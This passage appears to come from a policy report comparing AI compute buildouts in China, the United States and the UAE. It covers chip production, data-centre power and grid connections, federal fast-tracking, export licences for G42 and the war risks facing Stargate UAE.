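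Production should grow quickly in 2027 and 2028, as CXMT expands. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise roughly eightfold, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 1 million in 2028. That would still be around 1 percent of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to approach 100 million. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so its total output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times, leaving its output about 100 times Huawei's.

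Epoch AI also tested assumptions that favour Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If China's memory industry grew faster than analysts expect, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large increase, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts depend on export controls staying roughly as they are and on Nvidia meeting its schedule.

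### Horinger and other large clusters

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how the chip shortage affects a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

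Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated a total of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because outsiders could not see the chips. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth. Cottier and Bye searched China's main computing hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

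Horinger will probably fall further behind the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest planned American site should have 3.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation. This is not clearly faster than the 24 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for an American data centre, though a shortage of chips may have slowed the last stage.

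Some newer Chinese clusters sound much larger, but card counts can mislead because cards differ in speed. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, opened a cluster with 100,000 AI cards in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026. Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *GT Economic Investigates*, calls it the first fully domestic cluster of that size and reports that it could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for AI-generated text. The cluster would have 76,000 H100-equivalents if each card were as fast as an Ascend 910C, but only 17,000 if the cards were like those that Sugon's affiliate Hygon sold earlier, which ChinaTalk rates at about a sixth of an H100.

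DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but only about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes the site as a one-gigawatt data centre. If the chips use as much power as Epoch AI projects for the same chip at Horinger, 160,000 of them would need less than 300 megawatts. DeepSeek could secure enough electricity for the rest of the site long before it could get enough chips to fill it.

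Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* explains that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system outperforms Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system because it has five times as many chips, each a third as fast. A larger version, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's system, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Data between distant chips has to pass through shared switches, so the system works well only if programmers can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how often they can.

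### A large share of a small supply

Chinese chips can dominate China's market without being plentiful. Suppose China gets 100 units of computing power from Chinese suppliers and 100 from foreign ones. If export controls cut the foreign supply to 25 and Chinese production stays the same, the domestic share rises from 50 to 80 percent while the total falls from 200 to 125.

Chinese chipmakers appear to be gaining share in their home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Chinese sales would rise from about twice foreign sales to nearly four times. Huawei's production almost doubles over the same period, so much of the shift probably comes from growth in Chinese output rather than a decline in foreign sales.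 But Huawei's total output for 2026 is still smaller than the 1.1 million H100-equivalents installed at Colossus 2.

Cheap electricity helps China use inefficient chips, but the savings are small compared with the cost of building and equipping a data center. Electricity for Horinger's 170 megawatts of computing equipment, excluding cooling, would cost about $77 million a year at Ulanqab's price and about $136 million at the American industrial average. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, so the cheaper power saves less than 1 percent of that each year.

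The quantity of power is a bigger advantage. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while the Abilene site in Texas gets about 1,250, assuming each Abilene chip is worth 2.5 H100s. A Chinese company therefore needs around two and a half times as much grid capacity for the same computing power. This is a minor handicap in Inner Mongolia, though it would be a serious one in a place where a grid connection takes five years. At Horinger's rate, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, and in 2025 China added that much rated generating capacity roughly every 30 hours.

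## The United States: private capital, slow grids and federal fast-tracking

China can power more AI chips than it can make, while American companies can buy most of the world's best chips but often wait years for a grid connection. Even so, the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Developers have kept building despite slow grids because they can look for a state with faster connections, generate their own electricity, or pay far more than the usual price for it.

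They can do this because they have so much money. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion includes spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but it exceeds the roughly $600 billion a year that Chinese officials expect their whole country to invest in major energy projects. Most of the money for data centres comes from the parent companies' own funds and bonds, according to the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, though public incentives also contribute.

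### Waiting for a grid connection

A developer that wants to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Virginia and run it on grid power first secures an option to buy the land, which usually takes months. It may also have to ask the county to rezone the site. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes state and local zoning as a multiyear process and a leading cause of failed energy projects.

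Meanwhile, the developer applies for a grid connection. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the data centre added, check whether any equipment would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrades. If the developer accepts the estimate, a further study works out the physical connection, and the two sides sign an agreement. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) puts the median time from request to agreement at 34 months for power plants that signed in 2023, but data centres go through a similar process in a separate queue.

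The queue is long partly because joining it costs little. Developers submit speculative requests, and some ask to connect the same project in several places. By October 2025, data centre developers had requested 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. When an applicant withdraws, the upgrades it triggered may no longer happen, so engineers have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. In one extreme case, a new study tripled a wind farm's upgrade bill to $99 million after the farm had opened.

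| Stage | Typical wait | Overlap with other stages |
|---|---|---|
| Option on the land | Months | Usually first, since many grid operators want proof of land |
| Zoning and other permits | Up to several years | Can run alongside the grid study |
| Grid study and agreement | About 34 months (median for power plants) | Can run alongside permits |
| Transformers and circuit breakers | About 3 years | Can start early if the developer takes the risk |
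| Construction of the data centre | Up to 2 years | Usually starts once the permits are in place |
| New transmission line, if needed | More than 10 years on average | Rarely ready in time to help |

If the developer waits for the grid agreement before ordering a transformer, the grid study and the delivery alone take nearly six years. If it orders on the first day, both could be finished in about three years, but it may be left with a transformer it can't use. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market.

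Even a signed agreement doesn't guarantee that power will arrive on time. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a utility may promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpone them to 2029 because it can't get the equipment, often without paying a penalty.

Texas is faster, partly because it lets power plants connect before all grid upgrades are finished if they agree to reduce output when lines are full. OpenAI got the first 147 megawatts of its Abilene site running in 13 months, a little over half the national estimate of 24 months.

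### Generating power at the site

xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024. The company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines and planned to keep them as backup once the grid upgrades were complete. It had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, as Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports.

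At first few companies copied xAI, and SemiAnalysis noted that every other major AI cluster still ran on grid power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the firm was tracking binding orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI, but forecasts that on-site plants would power only about three gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells data about this market, so it has some interest in making it look important, but its account is less one-sided because it also reports the gap between orders and working plants.

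Large gas turbines now take at least three or four years to arrive, so companies are also buying smaller engines and fuel cells. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Together they can produce over 2.1 gigawatts for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment, leaving enough capacity to run the cooling and to make up for engines under repair.

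A power plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the most successful AI companies can earn $100 billion a year by selling access to models run on that gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in about 20 days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, which would pay for the plant in two and a half months. At either rate, a company with customers waiting can afford inefficient generators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that such a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American electricity price to open a data centre a year earlier.

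On-site plants avoid the grid queue but need air permits. Most gas plants face a full federal review, which can add years, if running at full output all year would emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant. States administer the rules and set their own lower thresholds, so developers look for a lenient state. xAI put its second large data centre, Colossus 2, in Memphis and its power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit, and in March 2026 its permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

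Building this quickly can harm people who live nearby. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed its first turbines.

### Batteries and flexible demand

Utilities plan for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and they usually assume that a data centre will draw its full power then. A data centre that promises to use less during those hours may not need to wait for every grid upgrade. Canary Media describes agreements under which Google reduces its data centres' consumption when demand is high. It also reports that the developer Aligned is paying for a large battery in the Pacific Northwest so that its servers can start sooner.

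Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, at the right times. Such a cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Duke University report also found that the existing system has room for "massive additions of data centers".

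Companies that wanted their servers running 99.999 percent of the time used to be reluctant to accept flexibility, but AI companies have become less demanding. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims for only 99 percent at many of its AI data centres, which have no backup generators. That target allows almost 88 hours of downtime a year, four times what the 0.25 percent cut requires. However, planned reductions would come on top of accidental failures, and stopping thousands of chips in the middle of a training run is technically difficult.

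Contracts are another obstacle. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that electricity markets pay generators to reduce output when there is too much power, but have no comparable system for getting large customers to cut demand when there is too little. This is starting to change. *Data Centers and the US Grid*, a collection of Utility Dive articles, reports that the federal regulator has approved a "non-firm" service on the central US grid, under which large customers accept that the operator may sometimes limit their power.

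### Does power limit American AI?

CSIS argues that electricity is the "binding constraint" on American computing power, meaning that companies could use more chips if they had more power. CSIS reports that America's nameplate capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and about 2024, but its firm, or dependable, capacity stagnated or fell. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, counts 84 percent of a coal plant's capacity as firm but only 13 percent of a solar farm's. Replacing ten gigawatts of coal with ten of solar therefore reduces firm capacity from 8.4 gigawatts to 1.3. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of firm supply in the same region.

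Ho, Edelman, You and Denain argued in a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky argued in a later Epoch AI guide that, because energy costs little compared with chips, companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. American electricity production was flat for decades because demand was flat, so that record is weak evidence of how fast production could grow if customers offered more money.

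Figures from 2026 support both sides. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, while the grid gains only about 15 gigawatts of firm capacity a year for all new customers. They calculate that spare capacity will run out by 2027. PJM's auction for 2027–2028 fell 6.5 gigawatts short of its reliability target. The researchers still forecast faster data centre growth, because they expect on-site plants to supply well over half of new sites from 2028.

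Running old power plants for more hours could also help in the meantime. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) finds that, if data centre demand is high, developers will not bring much additional generation online by 2030, and existing gas and coal plants will run more. This produces more electricity over the year but does not increase a plant's output at peak times, so it works best with batteries or customers who can cut their demand.

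CSIS is therefore right that electricity limits how soon many American sites can open. Its stronger claim, that power limits the national total more than chips do, is harder to support, because companies have kept adding data centres at record rates and can still build elsewhere, pay more or generate their own power. Keeping up that pace will be harder over the next two years, because the spare grid capacity will run out before most of the on-site generating equipment is due to start running.

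### What a year of waiting costs

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much delay costs. It models a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 megawatts at 4,317 locations across the mainland United States. For each location, it compares a grid connection with three off-grid systems: a gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs that combine solar panels and batteries. It simulates supply and demand hour by hour to find the cheapest version of each off-grid system that could keep the chips running 99 percent of the time.

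One solar design converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, the form the grid uses. The other uses direct current throughout, which suits chips and batteries. Avoiding the conversions made the second design 18 percent cheaper on average.

Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing lost while the chips waited for power:

adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction + operation + lost computing) / electricity delivered

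The analysis discounts later costs and electricity by 7 percent a year. It values each lost chip-hour at $2.40, the market price for renting an H100, so a year's delay for 100,000 chips costs about $2.1 billion. It assumes that a solar system takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state.

Grid power was usually the cheapest option before counting the cost of delay. For example, direct-current solar cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, while grid power cost 5.5 cents in Houston. Including the cost of delay made direct-current solar cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid cheapest in 15 percent. If gas plants took only three years, solar was still cheapest in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

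The ranking depends heavily on what an hour of computing is worth. In the median location, solar beat the grid only if a chip-hour was worth more than $1.61. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay at a 100-megawatt site costs $550 million, which is less than $1 per chip-hour because they treat most of the revenue as postponed instead of lost. At that value, the grid would be the better choice in most places. Holbrook and colleagues' revenue estimate implies around $12 per chip-hour, which would make the faster option better almost everywhere. The study's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a leading AI company than for a company that rents out ordinary servers.

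Some of the other assumptions also favour solar. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and that suppliers can provide direct-current equipment, some of which isn't yet available at scale. They also leave out the small gas engines that companies are buying because large turbines take so long to get. But they ignore the cost of upgrading the grid, which makes a grid connection look cheaper than it is. They base their grid waiting times on those for power plants, which may not match those for data centres.

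### What the federal government can speed up

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office in January 2025. His main order on data centres, Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025, covers AI projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, among others. It told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and coordinate permits, and asked the Commerce Department to arrange financial support. An executive order can direct federal agencies to use the powers Congress has given them, but it can't rezone a county or make a state approve a power line. Since zoning and grid connections cause much of the delay, the order probably helps most for projects that need federal permits, for example to build on wetlands.

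The order also opens federal land to data centres. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four sites for AI projects: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Anthropic had recommended using federal land because developers there can avoid state and local zoning. But a federal lease normally requires an environmental review, which a private site may not need, and the data centre still needs a power supply.

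In September 2025 the Energy Department started Speed to Power, a programme to get large transmission lines and power plants built faster. It relies mainly on funding and powers the department already had. The department's loan office can act much like a state development bank. In late 2025 it guaranteed $1.6 billion for the utility AEP to rebuild about 5,000 miles of transmission lines, and lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. The department has also used emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to keep old coal plants open, through orders that last up to 90 days and can be renewed.

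The most important federal decisions concern grid connections. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a power in the department's founding law to direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to act on connections for large customers by April 2026. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, while states control retail sales and local distribution. A data centre that connects directly to a transmission line does not clearly fall under either authority. Latitude Media reports that in December FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to let data centres locate at power plants, which may allow them to avoid waiting for new transmission lines.

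FERC acted on Wright's request on 18 June 2026. It found that the major grid operators' rules for large customers appeared inadequate and told the operators to fix or justify them. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will dictate the solution if they fail (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the decision, although Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that it stopped short of what the administration wanted.

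PJM wanted to be able to cut off large customers that had no matching new power supply. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The next month PJM proposed to study new data centres and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The review would take about a third as long as the 34-month median for past agreements, but it wouldn't make transformers arrive sooner. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, expects customers who can reduce their demand to benefit most from the reforms.

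### Chip factories and the stake in Intel

Washington has intervened more directly in chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to support factories and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in them. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent in 2025. The Biden administration paid the grants in stages as companies met construction and production milestones, much as East Asian state banks attached conditions to loans.

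In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to turn Intel's remaining $8.9 billion in federal support into a 9.9 percent stake in the company. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from a related defence programme. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it. The CHIPS Act doesn't expressly mention buying shares, so the deal's legal basis is a broad reading of the Commerce Department's contracting powers. Taxpayers can gain if Intel recovers, but officials gave up some of the leverage that Amsden considered essential to South Korea's success.

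TSMC's experience in Arizona shows that money can't easily overcome a shortage of skilled labour. The company announced its first factory there in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. Production still began at the end of 2024, four and a half years after the announcement. The $6.6 billion in CHIPS grants had little effect on this timetable, as the government finalised them only in November 2024.

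Once the factory was running, its early yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable factories in Taiwan, a TSMC executive said in October 2024. TSMC had brought a proven process and experienced engineers, whereas China's SMIC has to develop much of its knowledge itself. In 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. It made the first wafer there for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which left the United States dependent on Taiwan for that step.

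### A "Big AI State"?

Chen (2026), of the research institute Data & Society, argues in *The Big AI State* that these measures amount to a new industrial policy, with the Trump administration coordinating the AI market rather than deregulating it. The administration reduces the risks of building data centres and power plants, opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure, and buys shares in important suppliers. Chen thinks this uses public power to prop up investments in technology, fossil fuels and property, and probably does great harm to workers, communities and the environment.

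Private companies still choose most of the sites and provide most of the money, though Chen is right that the government has become much more than a referee. The $8.9 billion for Intel is about 1 percent of what the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026. In Mann's terms, federal officials have become freer to make deals with companies but not much more able to get a power line built across several states. In the 1970s, South Korea's government could deny credit to a company that missed its targets, whereas Microsoft or Google could borrow elsewhere if the US government refused to lend.

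Supporters of public funding argue that private companies may be slow to make some investments. A transformer maker, for example, might not build a new factory if it fears that the AI boom will end before the factory pays off. Anthropic proposes loans, guarantees and strategic reserves for such equipment. Anthropic would benefit from these measures, but the same transformers could serve homes and other industries if AI demand fell.

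Subsidies for data centres are harder to defend. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to speed up approvals rather than spend scarce public funds on such a lucrative industry. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, says the industry is seeking federal help with chips, construction approvals and energy. If a data centre can earn back the cost of its power plant within months, it will probably go ahead without a subsidy.

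### Local opposition

Electricity bills are one reason people object to data centres. When a utility upgrades the grid for a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers. Newkirk and colleagues cite an estimate, from a report for Virginia's legislature, that typical households could pay $37 more a month. The evidence on actual prices is mixed. Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025, since a large customer can also help to pay for existing lines. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose by 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. More states are setting special tariffs for large customers, which can protect households if data centres have to pay for the upgrades they need.

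Residents also object to noise, water use and pollution. The civil rights organisation NAACP held an event called "Stop Dirty Data", according to Axios. Some local governments have responded with moratoria, which suspend approvals while officials write new rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project there.

Lawsuits now challenge such moratoria as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline that the newsletter Faster, Please! listed. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation, so it would be hard to argue that every temporary ban is one. Developers may have better chances where a county exceeded its powers under state law or singled out one project. Even a successful lawsuit could take longer than a one-year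 moratorium.

Local opposition has done less damage to the American buildout than the dispute at Hanam has done to South Korea's grid, partly because a moratorium in one county may only move a data centre to another. Developers would have fewer alternatives if many counties with good power connections refused at once. Transmission lines are more vulnerable to local opposition because some have to cross a particular county.

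## The United Arab Emirates: fast power and imported chips

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies whose rulers can assign land and electricity to a data centre almost at will, and they have oil money to invest in it. Projects there face little of the local opposition that can stop a data centre in Missouri or Seoul. But the country makes no advanced chips, so its AI plans depend on American export policy. Since February 2026, a war with Iran has also exposed its data centres to missiles and drones.

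### One ruling circle

Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. This probably explains much of why they estimate just 22 months from approval to first running chips, the shortest time among the ten countries they studied. The desert heat is a small handicap. Building in a hot climate rather than in a cool country such as Finland adds about $60 million to the lifetime cost of a 100-megawatt site, about a ninth of what a year's delay costs in the United States.

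G42, an AI company, is at the centre of the buildout. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's investors include Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's $385 billion wealth fund. The two are also the founding partners of MGX, a state-backed AI investment fund, as DT Next's *Abu Dhabi-backed investment firm in talks to back OpenAI’s chip venture* reports. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala and is vice chair of MGX, and a G42 press release identifies him as secretary general of Abu Dhabi's AI council. The same few people can therefore choose a project, finance it, have a utility supply it and decide which company runs it.

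Because one group controls both the utility and the developer, neither has to wait for the other to commit. However, Evans thought that successful developmental states also needed officials who could refuse a firm, and it is hard to imagine an Emirati regulator turning down a company the president's brother controls. The main outside checks on G42 are its customers and the US government. According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025), G42 was negotiating in September 2025 with Google, Microsoft and other American companies it wanted as tenants, but had no agreements yet.

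### Stargate UAE

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. G42 leads the project, and its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

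At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the campus draws all 5 gigawatts, that implies current national demand of about 20 gigawatts. Chinese data centres can join a grid that other customers largely pay for, but the Emirates would have to build much of the supply specially for its campus and would have few other uses for that power if the chips failed to arrive.

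As of mid-November 2026, the campus was mostly a plan. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described them as "expected" on 26 October. On 17 November, a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), said they were "supposed to be live this year". If this first phase starts running by the end of December, it will have taken about 19 months from ground-breaking. That would be slightly faster than the 22-month estimate, but slower than the 13 months OpenAI took to get the first part of its Abilene site in Texas running.

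The Emirates has more data-centre capacity than its neighbours, with 476 megawatts operating across data centres of all kinds, according to Al Bayan's *The UAE Leads the Gulf in Data Centre Capacity with 476 Megawatts* (2026). That is less than half the average load of the data centres in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab.

### Permission to buy chips

A Biden-era rule would have capped the Emirates' imports of advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before the campus was announced, according to a minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the two governments were discussing 500,000 of the best chips a year until 2027, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building in the Emirates. In return, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. At the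 Abilene site's rate of just over two kilowatts per chip, each year's 500,000 chips would fill about one gigawatt of data centres.

The first chip licences, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. A month later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips would use only a little over a third of the campus's first 200 megawatts.

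American officials mainly worried that China would get the chips or use them remotely. G42 removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports that Microsoft's president also joined G42's board. The deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

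In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. Two months later the State Department said that G42 was still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department said that G42 did already have a separate secure computing environment running.

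The rules became much looser on 10 July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 can import AI chips without a licence, as can Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations and all other buyers still need a licence, though the Commerce Department intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX.

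Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or successfully reapply. TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment. The deadline is a problem for G42's planned multi-gigawatt campus, which would have power plants but empty data halls if the company could not import chips after that date.

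Washington's control over chips works somewhat like South Korea's control over credit in the 1970s. Washington gives G42 access to chips that the company cannot easily get elsewhere, for a limited time and on conditions. But South Korean officials wanted their companies to become competitive exporters, whereas the American conditions protect American technology and bring investment to the United States. Some Democrats in Congress suspect that private interests also played a part. At the February hearing, they pointed out that a company with ties to Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Helberg rejected the implication that the purchase had won the Emirates its chips, and no authority has found wrongdoing.

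### The war with Iran

After American and Israeli airstrikes began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

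The alliance with the United States gives the Emirates access to chips but also makes their data centres a target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites Emirati support for the American operation against Iran as a reason for the looser rules.

The government is now reconsidering the campus's design. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead at the original site with extra protection, and the other four to be spread around the country. Officials are considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

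Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own power lines, cooling and guards. The mountains are also in and around Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, emirates with their own rulers, so Abu Dhabi's leaders might have to negotiate more than they do in their own emirate.

Even undamaged projects have become more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war insurance cost $5 million after the fighting began, 19 times as much as before. Insurers also offered less cover. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive construction materials, and made it harder to attract engineers.

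Phillips-Robins and colleagues added such costs to their financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre. Without the war, the Emirates ranked first, with returns 3.5 percent higher than in the United States.

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computer equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of investment | Returns compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
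| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower (sixth of ten) |

Delay seems to explain only about half of the fall in the long-war scenario. A year's delay lowers the value of an American site by about 5.5 percent. If the loss is the same for an Emirati site, insurance and construction costs must account for most of the other six points. In a simpler calculation with a delay of a year and a half, the UAE drops only to fourth.

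Phillips-Robins and colleagues stress that good data on the war's effects are scarce. Their insurance assumptions could be too low, since the quoted price of $5 million is 5 percent of the amount insured. At that rate, insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion, compared with $300 million a year in the long-war scenario. But premiums may fall once the fighting stops, and the Emirates is rich enough that it could bear some of the risk itself.

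### What a host government gains

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government that hosts data centres can tax them, inspect them, require local partners and decide where data must stay. They also expect hosts to have a say in which safety tests AI models must pass and which uses are allowed. A host could gain some of the leverage of an oil exporter. Nobody can stockpile AI services, so a country with a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage by credibly threatening to switch it off.

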